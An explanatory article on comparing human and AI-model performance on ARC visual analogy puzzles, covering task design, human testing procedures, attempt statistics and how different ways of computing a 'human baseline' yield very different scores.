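# Comparing human and machine performance on ARC-style visual analogy tasks: what behavioural studies can and cannot show about shared reasoning

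## ARC puzzles and the question of shared reasoning

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed them by hand and introduced them in 2019 as a test that both people and computer programs could take. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, though researchers who study people mostly still call it ARC. Other researchers have since written ARC-style tasks, some easy enough for young children.

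Researchers who give these puzzles to people and AI models usually want to compare their scores and also to learn whether a model that colours in the right cells has found the same idea in the puzzle that a person would. At first the models did too badly for this second question to matter much. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the best programs in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, with three guesses at each. By November 2026 the leading models solved 98.5% of ARC-AGI-1, according to *Results*, the score table of ARC Prize, which now runs the tests.

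Most of the models in these comparisons are large language models, which are networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They write an answer by repeating that prediction. A multimodal model takes in images as well as text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers.

### What a task contains

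ARC tasks have an average of 3.3 demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with the output grid that the hidden rule produces from it. Each task also has a test grid (occasionally two or three) that comes without its output. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell takes one of ten colours. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gave solvers no answers to choose from, so they must decide the output's height and width and fill in every cell. An answer with any wrong cell scores zero. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid to account for manual slips and tasks that might be slightly ambiguous.

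Solvers draw the answer themselves, so they are very unlikely to get it right by guessing. Ten colours allow a billion different 3×3 grids, and most ARC grids are much larger. For this reason, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, preferred the format to that of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the classic intelligence test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern from a few options. Wrong answers are also more informative when solvers draw them, because the mistakes show something of how the solver understood the puzzle.

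Psychologists class ARC tasks as visual analogies. The tasks closely fit the analogy form "A is to B as C is to what?", where A is the demonstration's input, B is its output, C is the test grid, and the solver supplies the answer. The solver has to find the relation between A and B and apply it to C, which may differ from A in colour, size and layout. Mitchell grouped ARC with older puzzles of this kind, including letter-string problems (if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?) and Bongard problems, in which the solver has to find the concept that separates six pictures on the left from six on the right.

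The label "visual analogy" needs some care because it suggests how people solve these puzzles. Chollet also described them as program synthesis, the search for a short computer program that turns every demonstration input into its output. A solver could in principle do well by either method, and we can't tell from the puzzle format which one it used. People and models also receive different input, since people look at coloured pictures and most models read rows of digits.

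ARC-AGI-2 keeps the original grids and demonstrations but makes the rules harder, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains. The later ARC-AGI-3 replaces both with small interactive environments that the solver explores turn by turn, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. Nearly all behavioural comparisons with people concern the static grids.

### Why Chollet designed it this way

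Chollet began by criticising how AI researchers measured progress. When a person plays chess well, we can reasonably infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may come from its programmers' knowledge or from more practice than any human could complete. Chollet argued that with enough of either, developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like, so its score is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar task.

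Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

where priors are what the system already knows that bears on the task, experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, and generalization difficulty is, roughly, how far the test departs from what the system has met before. Of two systems that reach the same skill on the same task, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice counts as more intelligent. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a person or for a large model. ARC was an attempt to hold the bottom of the fraction roughly steady by design.

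Chollet based ARC's priors on core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that people have a few basic systems of understanding from very early in life. One concerns objects, which hold together, persist when hidden and affect each other by contact. The others cover goal-directed agents, small numbers, and elementary geometry such as inside and outside. ARC tasks are meant to draw only on these systems. They contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things such as cats, and quantities stay below about ten. A typical rule might have a red shape slide until it touches a blue one.

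Chollet gave each task its own rule to limit the advantage of experience, so learning one rule does not reveal the next. He also kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not solve them in advance and write the answers into a program. The other 800 were published online, and the training data of a language model that learns from web text may well include some of them.

These two features were meant to make a fair comparison between people and machines possible. Chollet held that in such a comparison both sides should be able to learn the same range of tasks, start from similar knowledge and reach the same fixed level of skill. The comparison is then about how much experience each side needed to reach that level. "Comparing maximum realized skill does not constitute an intelligence comparison," Chollet wrote. A table that lists a human percentage beside a model's falls well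 short of that standard, especially when the model was trained on a large body of human writing and the test was designed for a solver with little beyond core knowledge.

Chollet acknowledged that no study had shown that ARC scores predict anything outside the test, that it was unclear whether the tasks captured core knowledge correctly, and that an unforeseen shortcut might let a program succeed without the ability the test was meant to measure. He compared the hopes for ARC to those Allen Newell had placed in chess in 1973, and accepted that they might prove just as wrong.

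### One demonstration, several rules

A correct answer can leave the solver's rule unknown, as a small example shows. Each grid is 3×3 and empty except for one coloured cell. Grid A has a red cell at the top left, grid B has a red cell at the bottom right, and grid C has a blue cell at the top right. Where should the blue cell go to complete the analogy?

The rule "move the cell to the opposite corner" sends the blue cell in C to the bottom left, while "move the cell to the bottom right" sends it to the bottom right. Both rules fit the step from A to B, so the item is ambiguous, and a researcher who marks only one answer as correct is scoring a preference between rules. Other rules also fit. For example, flipping the grid over the diagonal from top right to bottom left turns A into B but leaves the blue cell in C where it was, so a solver who followed that rule would seem merely to have copied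 C.

A second demonstration in which a yellow cell goes from the top right to the bottom left rules out the "bottom right" rule and the diagonal flip. It does not rule out "turn the whole grid by 180 degrees", which puts the blue cell in the same place as "move to the opposite corner". These two rules give the same result whenever the grid has a single cell in a corner, so more demonstrations of that kind cannot distinguish them.

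A test item with more coloured cells separates the two rules. If the top row of the new test grid is empty, green, blue, the two coloured cells form a small bar in the top right corner. A solver who slides the bar to the opposite corner keeps its colours in order, while one who turns the grid reverses them.

| Rule | One blue cell at top right | Top row reads empty, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the opposite corner | Blue at bottom left | Bottom row reads green, blue, empty |
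| Turn the grid by 180 degrees | Blue at bottom left | Bottom row reads blue, green, empty |
| Move to the bottom right | Blue at bottom right | Bottom row reads empty, green, blue |

Some solvers might see two separate cells instead of a bar, move only the blue one and leave the green one in the top row. That answer also differs from the rotation, so the item still distinguishes these solvers from those who used rotation, and it shows what they counted as an object.

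Full ARC tasks have several demonstrations and richer grids, so they exclude many more rules than this toy example does, and more than simplified versions do. Opiełka and colleagues used a single demonstration per item to keep the classical A-B-C-D form, and found that some items had more than one valid solution. They treated this as an opportunity, since a solver's choice between two valid answers is evidence about its strategy.

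### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance and competence. Performance is what a solver is observed to do on a test, such as its accuracy, and competence is the underlying ability that the test is meant to measure. For example, a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s, and Firestone (2020) applied it to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

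Firestone illustrates the idea with examples from developmental and animal psychology. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists measured where babies look, which requires no control of the hands, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did know something about gravity. A chimpanzee raised among people never speaks, but this may be because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. In both cases the researchers removed an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question, which reduced the difference between babies and adults but left the difference between chimpanzees and children.

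Performance can also exceed ability, as when a student passes by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complained that researchers who study language models attend almost entirely to this possibility, explaining away a model's success as a trick while taking its failure at face value. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) makes the same complaint about analogy tests. A model can fail for reasons other than lacking the ability under test. This is easy to demonstrate with reasoning models, which may fail a problem when limited to a few intermediate steps but solve the same problem when allowed more.

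Researchers disagree about what counts as competence. Millière and Rathkopf would credit a model with competence at addition if it had learned a general method unlike the one people use, because the method works on new cases. They would not credit a model that looked up memorised sums. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) are concerned with a different competence, the ability to reason with the abstractions that people use, which ARC was built to test. A model with a reliable method unlike people's would meet Millière and Rathkopf's standard but not this one. Much of the argument over whether models "really" reason on ARC depends on which standard someone has in mind, and only the standard of Beger, Yi and colleagues bears directly on shared reasoning.

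### Three questions in one

"Does the model reason like a person?" often combines three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the model can solve the tasks at all, which accuracy can measure within limits. Mitchell described neural networks that did well on computer-generated puzzles in the style of Raven's, but the method of generating the puzzles introduced biases that a network could exploit without any of the abstraction the test was meant to measure.

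Another question is whether the model solves the same items as people. If a person and a model each solve 50 of 100 tasks, they could have anywhere from 0 to 50 solved tasks in common, and we would expect about 25 if their successes were unrelated. But a model that solves 98 must share at least 48 of the person's 50, however it solves them, and its two failures are too few to compare usefully with the person's. High accuracy has therefore made overlap harder to study on the static tasks. Even a strong overlap might only mean that large, crowded grids are hard for both people and models.

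A model may solve these tasks in a different way from people. Beger and colleagues give an example from ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style tasks, in which the answer is a single cell. One person's rule was to take the colour in the middle of the input, which was the intended rule, the abstraction that the task's designer had in mind. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 output a rule that treated the colours as numbers: find the numbers that appear least often, put them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This produced the correct cell, but the rule was unintended, meaning that it fits the demonstrations through some other pattern. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) draws a related distinction between mechanisms that are sufficient for a visual reasoning task and mechanisms that are necessary for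 it. If several mechanisms are sufficient, success alone does not show which one was used.

Solving a puzzle "the same way" can also mean more than using the same rule. Rotating any grid by 180 degrees gives the same result as flipping it left to right and then top to bottom. One solver might picture a rotation and another might do two flips, and no test item would make their finished answers differ. To tell them apart, a researcher would need other evidence, such as the order in which they filled in the cells or their own account of what they did.

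## How adults are tested on ARC

Psychologists at New York University ran the first behavioural study of people on ARC and, later, the largest. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave 40 ARC tasks to 95 people in *Fast and flexible*. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) extended this to 1,729 people and all 800 public tasks in *H-ARC*, and published the data in 2025 as *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. Both studies closely followed the procedure Chollet had proposed, so their sessions were similar. Almost every step of a session can change people's scores without any change in how well they reason.

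### Recruitment and practice

H-ARC's participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. LeGris and colleagues recruited them through CloudResearch, a service that screens these workers, because careless workers would have lowered the average. Where participants are recruited also matters. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave the same 75 ARC tasks to two groups. People recruited through a university job board solved about 90%, and Mechanical Turk workers solved about 80%. An experimenter supervised the first group by video call, and the pay and screen layout also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to who was recruited.

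Participants in H-ARC watched animated instructions and then had to solve an easy practice task before continuing. This raises the average score a little, because anyone who could not use the editor never reached the real tasks. Participants then took a short quiz on the instructions, with unlimited tries, which probably served more to teach people than to screen them out. Chollet wanted ARC to be solvable without specific practice, so the practice task departs slightly from his aim.

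Chollet divided the 800 public ARC tasks into a training set of 400 and an evaluation set of 400. Developers could use the training set to build their programs, and people could use it as a mock test. Each H-ARC participant received five tasks chosen at random from one of the two sets.

### Drawing the answer

The screen showed the demonstrations, the test grid and an empty 3×3 grid for the answer. Participants set the answer grid's height and width from menus, picked colours and filled in cells one at a time or several at once. They could also flood an area with colour or copy all or part of the test grid. LeGris and colleagues added an undo button, which Johnson and colleagues had not provided.

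These tools save work and prevent slips, especially when the answer is a large grid that differs from the test grid in only a few places. But the editor also makes other mistakes possible. Participants who forget to resize the grid will be wrong whatever they draw, and those who copy the test grid can submit it unchanged with one more click. About 32% of wrong answers on training tasks and 27% on evaluation tasks had the wrong height or width. Some of these participants must have misunderstood the rule, but others may have understood it and made a mistake with the menus.

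### Attempts, explanations and pay

After submitting an answer, and before learning whether it was right, participants wrote down the rule in words. The program then told them only whether the answer was correct. They had three attempts, and those who got the first one wrong wrote a second description at the end of the task. Having to explain a rule might lead people to notice that it doesn't fit, which would help on later attempts. It also makes the session longer, which gives people more reason to drop out.

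Individual tasks had no time limit, which favours careful solvers, but the pay gave people a reason to hurry. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 for a session that averaged 23 minutes for the training set and 29 for the evaluation set. They added $1 if the participant had solved and adequately described one randomly chosen task. Each participant had five tasks, so solving one more raised the expected bonus by about 20 cents. Johnson and colleagues offered the same bonus over ten tasks, so solving one more added about 10 cents. A worker who cared only about hourly earnings would have done best to guess quickly.

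ARC Prize paid far more when it tested people on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, participants came to a test centre in San Francisco and received about $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each environment they solved. The tasks were too different for us to infer the effect of higher pay from the scores. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to give similar people the same static tasks at different rates of pay.

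### Who and what the average leaves out

The average score also depends on whose data researchers keep. Ahn and colleagues analysed only the online participants who had solved more than ten tasks, which removed 13 of 233 people and must have raised the average. Removing tasks has a similar effect. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize dropped any task that fewer than two people had solved within two attempts.

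LeGris and colleagues kept the data from participants who left early, but they have no data on the tasks those people never tried. On the training set, 90 of 783 participants left early, and on the evaluation set, 242 of 946 left early. If people tended to leave because they found the puzzles hard, the average accuracy over completed tasks is too high.

LeGris and colleagues simulated the missing results to see how much they could change the averages. For someone who had completed three tasks, they drew two more at random and counted both as failures, then repeated the exercise counting both as successes. The average could lie anywhere from 73.3% to 77.2% on the training set and from 55.9% to 68.9% on the evaluation set. The researchers point out that neither extreme is realistic, since some people leave because of technical trouble or lack of time. Still, the 13-point range on the evaluation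 set is wide enough to change whether a model scoring in the sixties counts as above or below the average person.

### Johnson and colleagues' 40 tasks

Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study solved 84% of their tasks on average, and the most common score was ten out of ten. Success rates were at least 80% on 26 of the 40 tasks, but only 38% on the hardest. Tasks that involved logic, rotations or flips tended to be harder than simple changes of colour. The researchers drew the 40 tasks at random, but only from training tasks with one test grid and an answer no larger than 15×15, so the 84% does not describe ARC as a whole.

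The editor recorded every action. On average, people looked at a task for 36 seconds before their first action and took about three minutes in total. For one task, in which participants had to line up red and yellow shapes with a blue one, Johnson and colleagues mapped every state of the answer grid that participants passed through on the way to a solution. The routes varied, but many passed through the same few intermediate grids, which usually contained whole objects. Some people drew one complete shape after another, while others copied the test grid and then moved the shapes.

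Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that people plan in terms of objects, and thought it might be an important difference between people and the programs of the time. The records do show that people draw object by object. They are weaker evidence about how people find the rule, because people may do much of that work in the 36 seconds before their first click. The records also depend on the editor. H-ARC logs changes to cells, whereas the editor behind *ARCTraj* (2025) logs actions on whole objects, so its records would look object-based even if the person had been thinking about single cells.

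The written descriptions averaged 20 words. Johnson and colleagues measured how similar people's wording was by dividing the number of different words used for a task by the total number of words. The ratio was 0.41, against 0.68 when they shuffled descriptions between tasks, so people who had solved the same task used much the same vocabulary. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since they all saw the same colours and shapes. Tasks with longer descriptions also had lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.50). This fits the idea that rules are harder to find when they are harder to put into words, but complicated rules would produce the same correlation because they are both harder to find and longer to describe.

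A description can also be clear to its writer but useless to anyone else. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test, which was whether a second person could solve the task from the description without seeing the demonstrations. LeGris and colleagues awarded the bonus for any full sentence relevant to the task, so H-ARC's descriptions will vary more in how much of the rule they capture.

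### H-ARC's 800 tasks

About 12 people tried each training task in H-ARC and about 10 tried each evaluation task. The figures below are averages over tasks.

| Task set | Solved on first attempt | Within two attempts | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| Evaluation | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. In total, 74 training tasks and 22 evaluation tasks were solved by everyone who tried them, while five tasks in each set were solved by no one. That leaves 790 of the 800 tasks that at least one person solved. LeGris and colleagues treat this as evidence of competence, meaning that people can in principle solve nearly all of ARC, and treat the average as a measure of performance. They acknowledge that the average describes online workers paid at one rate and might change with another.

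The evaluation set is clearly harder, but the reason is less clear. Its answer grids are larger, averaging 235 cells against 136 in the training set. Yet grid size had almost no relation to accuracy within the evaluation set (a correlation of −0.02) and only a weak one within the training set (−0.16). People also spent longer on evaluation tasks, about six and a half minutes per attempt against four and a quarter. LeGris and colleagues estimated thinking time by adding up the pauses of more than five seconds in successful solutions, and this was also longer for evaluation tasks, at 97 seconds against 66. These results suggest that the evaluation rules are harder to work out, not just that the answers take more work to draw. However, different people took the two sets, so a small part of the 12-point difference in accuracy could come from the participants.

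LeGris and colleagues compared people with two AI systems from 2024. One was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read the grids as text and solved 21% of a sample of 150 evaluation tasks within two attempts. The other used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 8,000 candidate programs and submitted the outputs that most of them produced. It solved 42%, against 60% for people. Current models have long overtaken both systems, but the comparison of their mistakes with people's is still a useful example of method.

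Grids with the wrong dimensions made up 8% of the GPT-4o system's wrong answers and 10% of Claude's, a far smaller share than for people. Copies of a grid already on the screen made up 4% of the GPT-4o system's wrong answers, 2% of Claude's, and between 9% and 10% of people's. These differences may come partly from the editor, because people had to operate menus and a copy button and the models did not.

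LeGris and colleagues also counted how many cells had to change to correct each wrong answer of the right size. The average was 19% of the grid for people and for both systems. But people's wrong answers differed from a system's in an average of 25% of cells, and the researchers concluded that people and machines make substantially different errors. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two people's wrong answers differ. If two answers each had 19% of their cells wrong, but in entirely different places, they would differ in 38% of cells, so an average of 25% is compatible with a good deal of overlap.

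### What a second and third attempt add

On the training tasks, people's accuracy rises from 59.9% on the first attempt to 76.2% within three. This is much lower than the roughly 94% they would reach if each attempt had an independent 40.1% chance of failing.

One reason for the shortfall is that tasks differ in difficulty. If everyone solved half the tasks on the first attempt and nobody ever solved the other half, accuracy would stay at 50% however many attempts people got. If each attempt at any task instead had an independent 50% chance of success, accuracy would reach 75% after two attempts.

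We can estimate how much this matters in H-ARC. First-attempt accuracy varied across the training tasks with a standard deviation of 24.8 percentage points. Some of that variation is luck, because only about 12 people tried each task, and removing the luck leaves about 21.2 points. The average chance of failing twice is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance between tasks:

0.401² + 0.212² ≈ 0.161 + 0.045 = 0.206

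This brings the prediction for two attempts down from 84% to about 79%. We would expect the same rate if a new participant took over after a failed first attempt. When the same person tried again, the two-attempt rate was only 72.6%, even though they knew their first answer was wrong.

The remaining seven points or so must therefore have to do with the person. People certainly differ. If everyone had a 76% chance on each of five tasks, about 26% of participants would solve all five and fewer than one in a thousand would solve none. In fact 40% solved every training task they tried and 9% solved none. (People who left after a task or two account for some of these extreme results.)

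People also persist with a wrong rule. The first 340 participants on the training set could submit the same grid twice, and about 8% of their wrong second and third attempts repeated an earlier answer. LeGris and colleagues then blocked exact repeats, which may have raised later scores slightly by preventing wasted attempts. But participants could still keep the same wrong rule and submit a slightly different grid, perhaps because they thought they had misplaced a cell.

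We can't tell from accuracy alone how much of the gap comes from differences in ability and how much from persistence. Suppose a person has no chance of solving the task in 24% of cases, and a 79% chance on every attempt in the other 76%. This simple model comes close to the real results, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Assumption, for the training tasks | First attempt | Within two | Within three |
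|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same chance of success | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| A new person makes each attempt | 60% | 79% | 88% |
| 24% of cases are hopeless and the rest have a 79% chance each time | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| H-ARC participants | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |

The 88% figure assumes that task difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions. The hopeless cases might be people who could never have found the rule, or people who could have found it if they had given up their first idea. H-ARC has better evidence on this, because participants whose first attempt failed described their rule twice. If both descriptions give the same rule, the person probably stuck with their first idea.

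LeGris and colleagues saw the gains as a sign that people are better than machines at correcting themselves after minimal feedback. On the evaluation tasks, people corrected about 24% of their initial failures on the second attempt, compared with about 6% for the GPT-4o system. However, that system's second answer was the next most common output from the same batch of programs, not a response to being told that the first was wrong, so the comparison does not isolate learning from feedback. People may also have used the second attempt to fix a drawing error, which requires no new idea about the rule.

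### Wrong rules, slips, fatigue and low effort

A participant may submit a wrong grid because they never found the rule, found it but slipped while drawing, were tired, or were not trying. Slips are the easiest to estimate. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched H-ARC's 9,449 wrong attempts for near misses, defined as answers of the right size with at least ten cells, no more than two of them wrong. Near misses made up 4.7% of the wrong attempts. If the share was similar among first attempts, counting every near miss as correct would raise first-attempt accuracy on the training set by only about two points.

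This count is approximate because someone with a slightly wrong rule can miss by a single cell, and someone with the right rule can draw a whole shape one row too low. But slips would have to be many times more common than near misses to explain most human failures.

Another 2% of wrong attempts were blank 3×3 grids, the editor's starting state. Those participants had probably given up or pressed the button by accident. About 11% were copies of the test grid or of a grid from the demonstrations. Some participants may have submitted a copy to skip the task, but others may have been trying to solve it and applied a wrong rule that produced a copy, like the diagonal flip that leaves a corner cell where it was.

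For the other wrong attempts, the 2026 reanalysis tried to reconstruct the rule the participant had followed. The researchers took a short program that solves the task correctly and had a language model edit a few of its lines until the program produced the participant's wrong grid. This worked for 49% of the attempts they tried to model, which suggests that many wrong answers come from a definite rule close to the right one. A match doesn't prove that the participant used that rule, because several different programs often produced the same grid.

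About 77% of the reconstructed attempts corresponded to rules that failed on every demonstration. A participant who believed such a rule could have discovered the problem by checking it against any one of them. The finished grid doesn't show whether participants were careless or knew the rule was wrong and submitted it because they had no better one.

Researchers can measure difficulty in drawing more directly by asking participants about it. In *ARCANA*, a set of ARC-style tasks based on everyday objects and physical events, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) had participants rate how hard each task was to think through and, separately, how hard it was to draw. Such ratings can show which tasks are tedious, but people who have misunderstood a rule may still rate the thinking as easy.

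Fatigue should matter less in H-ARC than in longer experiments. Ahn and colleagues found that people became faster but slightly less accurate over a session of up to 75 tasks and two hours, though the researchers could not tell whether tiredness or waning interest was responsible. H-ARC sessions were much shorter, with ten tasks each for the first 241 participants and five after that, when LeGris and colleagues cut the number to discourage people from leaving. Because they assigned tasks at random, fatigue could lower average accuracy but probably wouldn't make one task look harder than another.

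Low effort is the hardest of these causes to detect. A very fast wrong answer can suggest it, but people who are confident in a wrong rule also answer quickly. A long delay may mean hard thought or time away from the task. The 17% of evaluation participants who solved nothing could include people who were trying hard, people who were clicking through to collect the $10, and people who left after one discouraging puzzle.

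## Which human score a model is compared with

LeGris and colleagues found that people solved an average of about 60% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks within two attempts, but almost every task was solved by at least one person. Researchers could call either result "human level". A model that solved 80% of the tasks would do much better than the average person but still fall well short of the group's combined score. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize has published human scores of 60%, 66%, 75% and 100%, all from its own testing.

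### Six scores from one set of results

Suppose five people work on six tasks, and some run out of time before they have tried them all.

| Person | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | solved | solved | failed | failed | 4 of 6 |
| Ben | solved | – | solved | failed | solved | failed | 3 of 5 |
| Cara | – | solved | failed | solved | failed | solved | 3 of 5 |
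| Dev | – | – | failed | failed | solved | solved | 2 of 4 |
| Eve | – | – | failed | failed | failed | failed | 0 of 4 |

The group made 24 attempts, 12 of which succeeded, and exactly two people solved each task. There are at least six ways to turn these results into a human score.

| Human score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, counting untried ones as failures | 12 of 30 | 40% |
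| Average participant | Mean of the five people's success rates | 47% |
| All attempts together | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Average task | Mean success rate among those who tried each task | 60% |
| Best participant | Ana's 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Panel | Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% |

The averages differ because people did not all try the same tasks. Only two people tried Task 1 and both solved it, so the task counts for a sixth of the average over tasks but only a twelfth of the average over attempts.

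A model that solved five of the six tasks (83%) would beat everyone in the table and still score below the panel. The panel gets credit for a task whenever any two members solve it, so no member has to solve every task, and adding members can raise the panel's score but never lower it. Pooling also raises machine scores. According to ARC Prize, the best entry in the 2020 ARC competition solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team.

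The gap between a panel and an average is just as wide in real data. On the 200 ARCANA tasks, Chen and colleagues found that people averaged 69%, while 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. Both figures count answers with small slips as correct. Under strict marking, the average drops to about 58% but the panel figure only to 93.5%, because a task still counts if one person slips and two others get it right. The panel figure also depends on who is on the panel. One ARCANA task drew on Kepler's second law, and only one of six participants knew the law and solved the task. If a second had done so, the task would have counted as solvable.

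### How ARC Prize tested people on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize recruited 407 members of the public in San Diego and tested them in 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. They sat at computers in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, and had 90 minutes. Before the test, they filled in a short survey and completed a tutorial on the interface. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. Their jobs and backgrounds varied, and ARC Prize found no clear relation between their results and anything they reported about themselves, including experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

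The sample was varied, but ARC Prize did not design it to represent any particular population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a general method for comparing AI with people, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People in one city who can spare 90 minutes for a paid session may score higher or lower than that group.

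Participants worked on candidate tasks, many of which ARC Prize later rejected. It kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within their first two attempts. About a third of the candidates had more than one test grid, and these qualified if two people had each solved one of the grids, so a task could pass even if nobody had solved all of it. ARC Prize then sorted the hardest tasks it kept into three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each (public, semi-private and private), matched so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them.

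The human score is 100% because ARC Prize had removed every task that would have lowered it. The score does show, as ARC Prize concludes, that the tasks are feasible for people without special training, but it does not estimate how well any one person would do.

### Where the 60%, 66% and 75% come from

The 60% figure first appeared in the post that launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. In a table of scores, ARC Prize (2025) listed a "human panel" twice, once at 100% for tasks that at least two people had solved and once at 60% for the average. According to a note, the scores were for two attempts per task on the semi-private set, but ARC Prize did not explain in the post how it calculated the average. Testing continued until May, so the 60% may also be based on incomplete data.

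The other two averages come from the ARC-AGI-2 paper, which has changed its description of the second. In the 2025 version, ARC Prize reported that 75% of the people who attempted a test grid solved it, on average, and that the average test-taker solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. In the January 2026 revision, the 75% is still an average over tasks, but the 66% is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The paper does not explain the change. The two definitions of the 66% measure different quantities, like the 47% and the 50% in the example above, though the results can be close if most people try a similar number of tasks.

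Both figures probably describe an easier mix of tasks than models are tested on. ARC Prize put tasks that most people solved easily into the public training set, and the averages seem to include them. The 60% is the best of the three for comparison with models because it is the only one that ARC Prize linked to the semi-private set.

All these averages also depend on what counts as an attempt. In the paper, ARC Prize counted any task that a participant viewed for more than five seconds, so someone who looked at a task for six seconds and moved on was counted as failing it. Participants also had a financial reason to skip hard tasks. Someone who could solve easy tasks in two minutes each would earn $25 in ten minutes, compared with $5 for one hard task that took the same time. With more time, or with pay that rewarded persistence, people would probably have solved a larger share.

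The launch post lists an average human score of 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1. This is LeGris and colleagues' result for the public evaluation tasks after three attempts, although the note under the table describes the scores as using two. Their two-attempt figure is 60.2%, almost the same as the 60% for ARC-AGI-2. The similar scores don't mean that the two tests are equally hard for people, because ARC Prize's participants were paid far more and worked under supervision.

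Published solving times also disagree. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives an average of 2.7 minutes for completed tasks, and H-ARC's participants spent more than four minutes on each attempt at even the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Claiming that a model is faster than people would therefore need as much care as claiming that it is more accurate.

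### The criticism on LessWrong

In December 2025, when the best models had just passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that they were already better than the average person. It called ARC Prize's leaderboard misleading because it listed people at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, as though the newer test were slightly easier. The post took the 98% to be the score of one person who had tried all 100 private tasks. (ARC Prize had two people test those tasks, who scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every one.) The 100% is a panel score, and the post's author knew of nobody who had solved all 120 tasks in an ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set.

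This part of the criticism is right, but the critic's replacement for the 100% figure is less secure. The critic estimated from a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that an average of about 4.3 people had solved each evaluation task, then divided by the nine or ten who had reportedly tried it to get a human average of about 48%. A later reading of the same chart gave 4.8 people and about 53%.

The weak point is the number of people who tried each task. ARC Prize recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 per grid. Dividing that total by the 1,417 tasks that ARC Prize reported testing gives about 9.5, so "nine or ten participants per task" may count attempts at all of a task's grids. If about 7.3 people tried each grid, the author's two readings of the chart would give averages of 59% and 66%, in line with what ARC Prize published. We can't be sure, because the evaluation tasks may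 have had more testers than the other candidates.

The post offered two explanations for such a low human average. One was that some tasks might have two or three equally good answers, so even a perfect solver would often miss the intended one. ARC Prize had acknowledged in the launch post that certain tasks are ambiguous by design and need two guesses. But a solver who notices two good answers can submit both, so a perfect solver could fail only on tasks with three or more. Even with three, picking two at random would succeed two times in three. Models now give the intended answer to well over 90% of the tasks, which makes widespread ambiguity unlikely, unless the models have learned which kinds of answer ARC's designers prefer.

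The other explanation was that many tasks are well posed but very hard for people, and that some got through ARC Prize's filter by luck. The author pointed out that, if so, models could approach 100% while the average person stayed near 50%. This is roughly what has happened since.

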